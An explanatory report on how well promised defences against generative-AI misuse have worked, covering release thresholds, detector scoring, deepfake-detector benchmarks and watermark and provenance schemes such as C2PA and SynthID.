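# Promised countermeasures that underdelivered, from deepfake detection to AI text watermarking

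## Release thresholds, promised defences and how detectors are scored

People can misuse the text, images, audio, video and software that generative AI systems produce, for example to forge a recording of a politician, flood a site with propaganda or break into a computer network. Since the late 2010s, developers, online platforms and governments have often responded to such worries by promising that technical defences would keep up. These defences include detectors that recognise fakes, hidden marks in whatever a model generates, and software that removes abusive posts and fake accounts. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has to judge how far to rely on these promises.

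Some people accept that a model could cause serious harm but argue that attackers will need time to exploit it, and that defences will have improved by then. The issue arose in cybersecurity in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the general public because of its skill at finding security holes in software. Bruce Schneier, an American computer-security expert, expected "a mess" in the medium term and an advantage for defenders in the long run, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI hackers will shake up cyber-security*. He may well be right on both counts, but a developer that releases a model is also responsible for what happens in the medium term. It therefore needs a way to decide how much a defence that does not exist yet is worth on the day of release.

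### Release thresholds and credit

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how developers' handling of worrying models has changed. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for most of 2019. The industry then preferred to secure its models and release them, until restricted release returned with Mythos. Some large developers now write down *release thresholds* in advance. These are levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold a model.

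OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" covers capabilities that open a new kind of route. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in August 2026 the company could not rule out that the cybersecurity skills of Astra, a model it was preparing, reached the Critical level, and it paused any work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules without waiting for a final finding. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness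 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the 2025 text may no longer match its rules in every detail.

Anthropic's thresholds have changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

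A threshold's wording can make it depend on other people's defences. One of OpenAI's tests for High cyber capability is whether a model can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets". How hardened a target is depends on hospitals, banks and software vendors, so the same model could fall below the threshold if they improved their security. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they measure a model's raw capability or that capability combined with its surroundings. Some developers explicitly take the surroundings into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose critical level applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Under an outcome-based rule like this, a forecast of better defences can lower the assessed risk even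 if the model doesn't change.

A *countermeasure* is a technical or organisational defence meant to reduce harm from a capability. *Credit* is the amount by which an assessor lowers a risk estimate because they expect a defence to work. Credit can be zero. For example, in the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it required safeguards of its own. When credit is above zero, its size should depend on how likely the defence is to arrive in time, work and be adopted.

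### Safeguards at release and hardening by others

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe harm from AI in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user applies it, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. A developer can act on the first two steps, for instance by training a model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who may use it. Everyone else acts on the later steps. If a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff addresses harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, or limit what a stolen password gives access to. Bernardi and colleagues call these later measures adaptation and include AI-content detectors among them.

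The important difference for a release decision is whether the developer can test a defence beforehand. OpenAI's framework calls for a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. An internal advisory group then weighs the model's capability, the associated risk, the safeguards in place and their measured effect, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The list does not include defences that outsiders may build later. OpenAI allows one outside event to loosen its requirements, the release of an equally dangerous model by a less careful rival, but it must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened, which rules out relying on a forecast.

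Testing can also lead a developer to delay a release. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The six-week delay in Johnson's title appears to be separate, since Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it concerns the pre-training of the next model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI described a similar practice of reviewing models and safeguards together at each stage and holding back models that need more time.

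None of this makes a developer's own safeguards dependable. Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can sometimes remove its safeguards cheaply, and that thieves may steal the weights. Anthropic declines to offer guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers", who change their methods in response to the defence. Still, the developer has test results for its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model.

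A developer can only forecast *future hardening*, the defensive improvements that others are expected to make after the release decision, such as patching or better detectors. Patching depends on many people. Software makers must write each fix and test it for conflicts, and system administrators must test it again and install it without interrupting service. The national-security publication Lawfare recalls the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024, and judges that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* adds that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

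A developer can make hardening more likely by giving defenders a *head start*, a period in which they have a capability before attackers do. Anthropic gave this as its reason for offering Mythos to about 40 technology companies first, according to The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the related term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. She argues that the buffer always runs out because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly; a task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She says limited restrictions and earlier forecasts can lengthen the buffer, but allows that it may prove too short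 or the necessary changes too hard.

The developer partly decides how long a head start lasts, and it loses something with each week of delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game in which the developer first commits to a period of early access, and attackers and defenders then compete using whichever generation of model each can access. Because the developer considers its own losses from delay, it may choose a shorter period than would be best for society. The model relies on average repair times that nobody has checked against a real release, so *The Oracle's Gambit* does not give a specific number of weeks. A few weeks may be enough for software, since another Lawfare article suggests that defenders with early access to Mythos might have needed no longer. The same article contrasts software with biological risks, where the response includes developing vaccines.

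Defences against generated content divide along the same line, though less neatly. A *post-hoc detector* estimates whether a machine made a piece of content from the finished content alone, and anyone can build or run one. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to content as it produces it. *Provenance metadata* is signed information attached to a file that records its origin and edits; the main standard is C2PA. A developer can add watermarks and metadata on the day of release and test whether they are present. But they protect nobody until platforms preserve them and somebody checks for them, which is future hardening. OpenAI relied on such measures when it removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. It judged that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm, argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal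 level", and pointed to its work with C2PA.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which items are flagged. The *true positive rate* is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-made or genuine items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more genuine items. A true positive rate is nearly worthless without the false positive rate, because a tool that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%.

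To work out how often a flag is right, a user needs the *base rate* as well as the true and false positive rates. The base rate is how common the detector's target is in the relevant population. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 items, 20 of them fake, with a detector that has a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 18 | 2 | 20 |
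| Genuine | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 18 of the 20 fakes. But 5% of 980 genuine items is 49, so only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27%. With *b* for the base rate, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (true positive rate × *b*) ÷ (true positive rate × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

On a test set in which half the items are fake, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct. If one item in 1,000 is fake, fewer than 2% are correct. For 90% of flags to be correct in the example above, the detector's makers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.2% without missing any more fakes. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a tool that never flagged anything would classify 98% of the 1,000 items correctly, compared with 94.9% for this detector.

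Whether 27% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A platform that passes the 67 flagged items to a human reviewer saves most of the work and misses two fakes. If a university punished 67 students on the same evidence, 49 of them would be innocent.

Researchers often report a single figure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), which summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors on the same data, but it can hide how many fakes a detector catches at the cut-off an operator uses. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUC of 0.8. The first scores 60% of fakes higher than any genuine item and cannot tell the remaining fakes from genuine items. The second scores 60% of genuine items lower than any fake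 and cannot tell the remaining genuine items from fakes. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, the first catches about 60% of fakes and the second 2.5%.

All of these figures apply only to the material they were measured on. A new generator, video compression or a different language can change them, and an adaptive attacker will look for whatever changes them most.

### What to ask of a promised defence

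In forecasting, "base rate" also means how often outcomes of the kind being forecast have occurred before. Finding a base rate for promised defences requires asking the same questions about each one: who promised what, and by when; what measure would show that the promise had been fulfilled; how the tool performed in the laboratory, in ordinary use and against adaptive attackers; and who adopted it.

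In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a checkable goal. By 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties it had run that spring and summer. The promise had an owner, a date and a measure, though Anthropic judged the result itself and its own staff could do the work without outside help. A promise that "detection will improve" has no date or measure, so nobody can show that it was broken, and a developer has little basis for estimating how much credit to give it.

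Promised defences also fail in different ways. Some arrive late, and a longer head start might have covered the gap. Others arrive on time but catch too few fakes or accuse too many people, and then waiting longer helps only if someone has a reason to expect a better tool. Some work but go unused because platforms do not install them or users do not look, a problem that an obligation or a commercial incentive might solve but better research will not. Others are abandoned when their makers lose interest or money, which is a reason to ask who will pay for a defence after the model is released before giving any credit for it.

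## Deepfake detectors for faces, voices and video

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which AI has invented or altered what a person looks like, says or does. Governments and companies began paying for detectors before most people could make a convincing deepfake, so enough time has passed to check the early promises.

### How the detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers. Their developers train a neural network to tell real from fake using thousands of labelled images or clips. A typical video detector finds the face in a sample of frames, scores each frame and combines the scores. Audio detectors work similarly, using the raw sound wave or a chart of how its frequencies change over time. Developers don't have to specify which features distinguish a fake, but the network may learn incidental features of its training data, such as the lighting in one studio, that don't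 help it identify fakes elsewhere. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, told Columbia Journalism Review that detectors "become out of date if they haven't seen new data types" in training.

Other detectors look for physically or biologically implausible details. GovernmentCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* gives the example of checking whether a moving boat produces a realistic wake. For faces, researchers have used blinking, the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat, and a particular politician's head movements. These cues are easy to explain to a newsroom, but they work only until generators reproduce them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, already warns that unnatural blinking is a clue that quickly becomes outdated.

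Forensic methods look for traces of the software that made the fake. Many generators build an image by enlarging a coarser version, which can leave a regular pattern that is too faint to see but shows up in a frequency analysis. The pattern depends on the generator and not on who is in the picture, so a detector can use it on people who weren't in its training data but can miss fakes made with unfamiliar software. In one test that GIJN describes, a tool trained on AI-generated images rated a screenshot of a face-swapped Vladimir Putin as probably real because nobody had trained it on face swaps.

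### The early promises

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Media Forensics, or MediFor, from 2017 to 2020, according to slides by the US standards agency NIST (2020). DARPA said the playing field "currently favors the manipulator" and hoped to level it with a single platform that would detect manipulated images and videos automatically. Its more ambitious successor, Semantic Forensics or SemaFor, was meant to give analysts "the upper hand in the fight between detectors and manipulators" by automatically spotting fakes, working out who made them and judging whether the makers meant harm (DARPA, 2021). The agency declared the technology ready for the market in *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). It later hired the company Aptima to turn the research into products (Biometric Update, *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics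 to market amid deepfake surge*).

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested three SemaFor detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. On images, the detectors had AUCs of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One missed 99% of the fake images and every fake video. They note that the developers had trained these tools on output from a narrow range of older generators, and that the programme had ended, so the tools may no longer receive updates. The three detectors are only part of what SemaFor produced, but they were of little use against the fakes circulating about a year and a half after DARPA called the technology ready.

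In September 2019 Facebook, with Microsoft, several universities and others, announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes. Facebook's chief technology officer told Fortune (2020) that he wanted "to be prepared in advance and not get caught flat-footed". The company hired more than 3,400 actors and used their footage to make a training set of about 119,000 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the final test, in which Facebook ran the entrants' software on 10,000 clips that the entrants had never seen. Half of these clips came from the internet and the rest from new footage of actors. Of the 10,000 clips, half were fake.

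Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, correctly classified 65.18% of the unseen clips. None of the 2,114 entrants reached 70% on those clips. A different model scored 82.56% on the public test set, which entrants could use to check their progress. Seferbekov's model ranked fourth on that set.

The detectors' results look worse when broken down by type of clip. Facebook ranked entries by log loss, an error score that punishes confident wrong answers; a model that answered "50% likely to be fake" every time would score about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the clips of actors and 0.66 on the clips from the internet. It had learned to recognise Facebook's own fakes, but on other people's it did little better than answering 50% every time. When it was set to catch 90% of the fakes among the internet clips, only 54% of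 the clips it flagged were fake.

Dolhansky and colleagues were more positive. They noted that the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet clips, and concluded that training on Facebook's data carries over to real videos. It does, but an AUC of 0.734 is too low for automatic use. They also warned that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in practice, a rate at which false alarms would outnumber correct flags. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) compared the top five models on 4,945 of the test videos and found that all five were worse at identifying deepfakes of people with darker skin.

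The contest measured how well detectors worked, and Facebook published the disappointing result. Microsoft's Video Authenticator, announced in September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, did not allow such a check. The tool was meant to score each frame of a video for how likely it was to be manipulated. Microsoft gave no accuracy figure in its announcement and cautioned that all such methods sometimes fail.

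Intel made a bolder claim in November 2022 when it said that its FakeCatcher detector, which looks for the colour changes that blood flow causes in a face, was 96% accurate. When BBC News tried the tool on a small set of clips in 2023, it caught nearly all of the fakes but also called several genuine videos fake. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold and colleagues (2025) showed that recent face swaps can have a realistic pulse, because the heartbeat of the person in the original footage can carry over into the fake. A detector can therefore no longer treat a pulse as evidence that a video is genuine. Seibold and colleagues thought that the pattern of blood flow across the face might still give fakes away. They did not test FakeCatcher, so their result does not show how far its accuracy has fallen.

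### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The contest's clips from the internet date from before commercial voice cloning and image generators such as Stable Diffusion became popular. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled a newer test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from material that people had actually come across. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the general public, could submit suspicious media for checking. The team added posts that users of X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The test contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

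Seven people labelled each item real, fake or unknown. They traced the original where they could, consulted fact-checkers, and looked for signs such as lips out of sync with the sound. They then dropped the items labelled unknown. Since people tended to submit things they couldn't judge, the collection probably contains more hard cases than a normal social media feed.

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium on this material and on the datasets the detectors' makers had used. They report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are meant as relative falls, so a drop from 1.00 to 0.52 would count as 48%. The averages below, calculated from their results for each detector, match the reported figures for audio and images but give 41% for video.

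| Medium | Average AUC on makers' test data | Average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 38 | 41% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48 | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 43 | 45% |

Both ways of expressing the fall understate it, because they measure from zero rather than from 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The detectors lost between 89% and 97% of their advantage over guessing. The best of the nine, a video detector called GenConViT, fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

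Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) the same detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the other 40%. The average AUC rose to 0.90 for audio and 0.70 for video. Two of the three image detectors hardly improved, and one of those classified every image as fake. The gains for audio suggest that stale training data was a large part of the problem, which is encouraging because people can collect new data. But the fakes used for fine-tuning and testing came from the same year and the same sources. To keep the detectors current, somebody would have to keep collecting and labelling new material as generators change, and TrueMedia.org has since closed.

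Some fakes remained hard to detect even after fine-tuning. Accuracy was about 17% lower on videos with both real and fake faces, and 35% lower on videos altered somewhere other than a face. Most video detectors are designed for videos that are fake throughout and have altered faces. Background music reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by 18%.

Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven companies, as available in December 2024, under contracts that barred them from revealing which company's model produced which result. The most accurate got 89% of audio, 86% of images and 78% of videos right, but the third-best video model got only 59% right. The best video model caught 77% of fake videos, and its published scores imply that it also flagged about 21% of genuine ones.

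Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would be at least 90% accurate, a level that no commercial model reached, but they did not test any analysts. They inferred the figure from having a second person check a tenth of the labels, which showed that the two labellers disagreed on 7% to 9% of items. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people can agree and both be wrong. The labellers could also search for the original of a clip, while a detector has only the file, so the comparison may reflect the value of looking things up more than human eyesight. For audio, the comparison is biased in the detectors' favour, because the labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide whether a voice was synthetic.

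### Political fakes and war photographs

Lin and colleagues' September 2025 test covered far more than the SemaFor tools. It used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents. About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so calling everything fake would have achieved those accuracy rates. Four of nine commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, but none of the three tested on videos were. Several of the companies advertised accuracy of 98% or more.

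AUC is fairer to the detectors here because the share of fakes doesn't affect it. The best academic detectors reached 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos, well above the open-source results in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, perhaps because they were trained on a more recent and more varied dataset. Four commercial tools scored at least 0.94 on images. The most accurate of them, Reality Defender, caught about 94% of the fakes, and its published rates imply that it wrongly flagged four of 32 genuine images. On video, the best commercial AUC was 0.78, from Hive, a widely used moderation service that missed 66% of the fakes at its normal cut-off. Lin and colleagues' text describes the 66% as genuine videos called fake, but their accuracy figure only adds up if it refers to missed fakes. A lower cut-off would have caught more, but Lin and colleagues note that users rarely know which items are really fake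 and so have no way of choosing a better one.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot, scored highest on both images (0.97) and videos (0.85). Some paid chatbots can search the web, so they may have done well partly by finding news reports about a well-known fake. That is a good way to check a famous clip, but it won't help with one that appeared an hour ago.

For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots that ordinary people use. Many tools recognised a simple AI portrait, though ChatGPT failed to recognise one it had just made. The tools did worse on a seaside scene without obvious flaws, possibly because some had been trained mainly on faces. Only a few could analyse video, and their results were mixed. The tools did best on audio. Two of the seven that accepted it identified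 synthetic voices and music even after heavy alteration. Most detectors missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

The New York Times found that the tools were better at recognising genuine images than fake ones. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports more false alarms in a test of five detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used 15 authentic photographs from the war between the United States and Iran, and two AI-edited versions of each. One version only improved the lighting and blurred the background. The other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike.

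| Detector | Real photographs called AI-made (of 15) | Deceptive edits caught (of 15) | Cosmetic edits called AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 0 | 5 | 27% |
| Hive | 0 | 9 or 11 | 27% |
| AI or Not | 1 | 15 | 87% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 14 | 80% |
| ScamAI | 6 | 12 | 93% |

NewsGuard gives two inconsistent figures for Hive's deceptive edits. With 15 photographs, one mistake changes a rate by almost seven points, so the exact ranking means little. But the two tools with no false alarms caught the fewest deceptive edits, and the other three also flagged most of the harmless edits. Better training alone would not fix this, because part of the problem is a mismatch between what the tools detect and what readers want to know. A tool that detects any use of AI will flag a photograph that somebody has only used AI to brighten, while a reader wants to know whether the missile strike happened.

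False alarms also let people dismiss real evidence. After rumours that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. X users shared a Hive result that put the probability that the video was AI-made at 96.9%, and claimed this proved he was dead. Blachez and colleagues confirmed that the video was authentic by comparing it with other pictures of the café. They suspect that a light edit to the background caused the false alarm.

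### Where detectors help

According to The New York Times, banks and insurance companies are adopting detectors to look for AI-powered fraud. Detection is easier there than on a social media feed because a bank can require a clear view of the customer's face, which suits tools that specialise in faces. If a clip looks suspicious, the bank can ask for another document or call the customer back, so a wrong flag takes up some staff time and causes a short delay.

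The work a detector saves depends on its error rates. Suppose one in 20 of the recordings a company receives is fake, and the best commercial detectors perform as they did in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The video detector would send about 24% of the videos to a human reviewer, and 16% of those would be fake. The audio detector, with a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of about 7%, would send roughly a tenth of the audio recordings, and about 40% of those would be fake. Either detector would spare the reviewer most of the recordings. But the video detector would miss nearly a quarter of the fakes and the audio detector about a sixth, so the company would still need its other fraud checks.

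These figures are only illustrative, because fraudsters' recordings differ from clips on social media and none of the tests above measured how much fraud a detector prevents. On a smaller scale, The New York Times similarly recommends that journalists use a detector to support a suspicion and check the result against official photographs or other reporting.

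## Watermarks and origin labels for images, audio and video

A company that runs an AI generator can make detection easier by labelling each file before the user receives it, so that a checker only has to find the label. But the label helps only if it stays on the file and somebody looks for it. If any step fails, viewers see a video without a label and cannot tell which step failed.

### How the methods work

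The C2PA standard for provenance metadata is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft helped found. Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. A camera, image generator or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed a file. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret key. To check the file later, a program confirms that the signature is valid, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and compares a newly computed hash with the one in the record. If everything matches, the user knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The content may still be misleading, because a signer can sign a false statement.

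An image's origin record is stored in the file alongside the picture, so it is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the version that Google DeepMind built for images. After a generator produces an image, a program called an encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A matching decoder can later search for those changes. Because Google adds the mark after generation, the same encoder works with any generator. Google must also decide how strong a signal the decoder must find before it reports a mark, and when the decoder should give no answer, so the decoder has true and false positive rates like any other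 detector. A watermark usually holds less information than metadata, sometimes only a reference number.

Watermarks last longer than origin labels. SynthID survives screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Young and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed watermarks almost completely with little loss of image or sound quality. In another experiment, editing with a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, broke watermarks that could survive ordinary distortion. Young and colleagues expect that skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker.

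The third method, fingerprinting, leaves the file unchanged. The company computes a code from a simplified version of the image and stores it in a database with a note of the image's origin. Small edits leave the code the same or nearly so, so a later search can find altered copies. Platforms already use fingerprinting to find copies of known illegal images. TechNewsWorld reports that OpenAI keeps similar internal image and audio search tools for its video generator, Sora, which the company says can trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, but only people with access to the database can look it up. Different images can also produce the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

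| Method | After a screenshot | After a re-upload | After regeneration by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Lost | Often lost, depending on the platform | Lost |
| Watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Often lost |
| Fingerprint | Usually still matches | Usually still matches | Matches only if the new version looks nearly the same |

The entries for fingerprints, and for metadata after regeneration, follow from how the methods work and not from a test.

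Companies can also combine the methods. A watermark can contain a reference number for a stored copy of the signed record, so a checker can recover the record after a platform has stripped it from the file. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might find if a company used all three methods in a secure data centre and linked their databases. One combination was a missing record with a readable watermark and a matching fingerprint. They judged that 20 of the 60 would justify high confidence.

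The 60 are possible outcomes of a check, although The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* describes them as combinations of methods that the team tested under realistic attacks. Some outcomes will be much more common than others, so this does not mean that authentication works a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect that checks on most files will give no result until C2PA is more widespread.

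In all 20 high-confidence combinations, either the signed record is still attached and its hash matches, or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches. Both require an exact copy of the file. A screenshot or a platform's compression changes the hash, so Young and colleagues consider the result not good enough to show to the public, even if the watermark survives. They worry about "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. A watermark on a real photograph may reflect only a trivial AI edit, the same problem NewsGuard found when detectors flagged cosmetic changes to war photographs. Young and colleagues would rather show people where the edit is and what the original looked like.

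Their standard suits a court or newsroom that needs to know exactly what somebody changed. It seems too strict for a reader who only wants to know whether a picture has been through an AI tool, because a surviving watermark is good evidence of that even when the file is no longer an exact copy.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the White House's summary, they would develop "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated", such as watermarking. The full text allowed companies to use provenance metadata, watermarks or both for images, video and audio. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their systems had made a particular item. The text set no deadline. The commitment covered only systems "introduced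 after the watermarking system is developed", so the longer a company took to develop one, the later the promise applied.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included all seven of the earlier companies, as well as TikTok and X. Their commitments included "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The accord covered 2024 but set no deadline for marking, and a signatory could have kept this promise without marking any files. It also acknowledged that all the technical solutions had limitations.

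### Attaching the signal

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024, and later did the same for newer image models and Sora. The White House text accepted metadata in place of a watermark, so OpenAI can fairly claim that it started keeping its promise that year. But it did not add an invisible watermark, SynthID, to images from ChatGPT and its other main products until May 2026, almost three years after the pledge. OpenAI explained that the watermark can preserve a signal when the metadata doesn't survive. It extended SynthID to audio in July 2026.

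Google moved sooner, introducing SynthID in August 2023. *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that people had used Google's tools to create more than 100 billion images and videos by the spring of 2026. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and released a public checker for it in the summer of 2026. According to EBU Spotlight, a Reuters analysis in July found that the checker missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Either the signal or its decoder failed, which is serious because people crop images all the time.

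Many other generators add no mark, and their makers often have little incentive to start. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's change does nothing about images from these tools. This limits what marking can achieve. If 60% of the fakes on a platform come from generators that add a watermark, and the mark survives in 90% of those, a decoder that never missed a surviving mark would catch 54% of the fakes. An indestructible watermark would raise the figure only to 60%, and an attacker could avoid it by switching to a generator that adds none.

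### Keeping it and showing it

Sora videos have had both C2PA metadata and a visible logo that moves around the frame. In January 2026 NewsGuard tested how well chatbots could recognise these videos with and without the logo (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). Its analysts made 20 Sora videos based on false news claims and removed the logo with a free online tool. They then asked three chatbots whether each version was real and whether it was AI-generated. The table shows how often the chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-made, counting refusals to answer as failures.

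| Chatbot | Logo visible | Logo removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The visible logo failed as a safeguard, since anyone could remove it for free. The results are much weaker evidence about hidden signals, because the chatbots generally weren't equipped to read them. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter gave ChatGPT a Sora video with its metadata intact, and the chatbot claimed that there was none. ChatGPT warned users about its inability to detect AI content in only 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests, so most users would have had no reason to doubt its answers.

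Gemini did better when it had a hidden signal to check. In five further tests, Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible mark from images made by Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro, and Gemini recognised all five. Google has given Gemini access to a SynthID checker for this purpose. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the contrast with the Sora videos shows that detection depends heavily on whether a tool can read the signal.

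Metadata can also disappear before a video reaches social media. The Decoder's reporter found that Sora's download button preserved it, but saving the same video through the web browser did not. Platforms may also fail to label videos that arrive with metadata. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms and reported the results in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*. The exception was YouTube. OpenAI had attached the label in this case, so the failure lay with the platforms, several of which had signed the Munich accord.

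C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web, but a company can join without showing labels to its users. According to The Decoder, Microsoft, which owns the social network LinkedIn, made no binding commitment to follow its own researchers' recommendations when MIT Technology Review asked.

Watermarks depend less on the platforms' cooperation. After the American senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, people shared screenshots of a fabricated image of him on several platforms that summer. The Next Web reports that the image's SynthID mark survived and exposed the hoax. A watermark works best in this sort of case, because the image came from a generator that adds one and apparently nobody had seriously tried to remove it.

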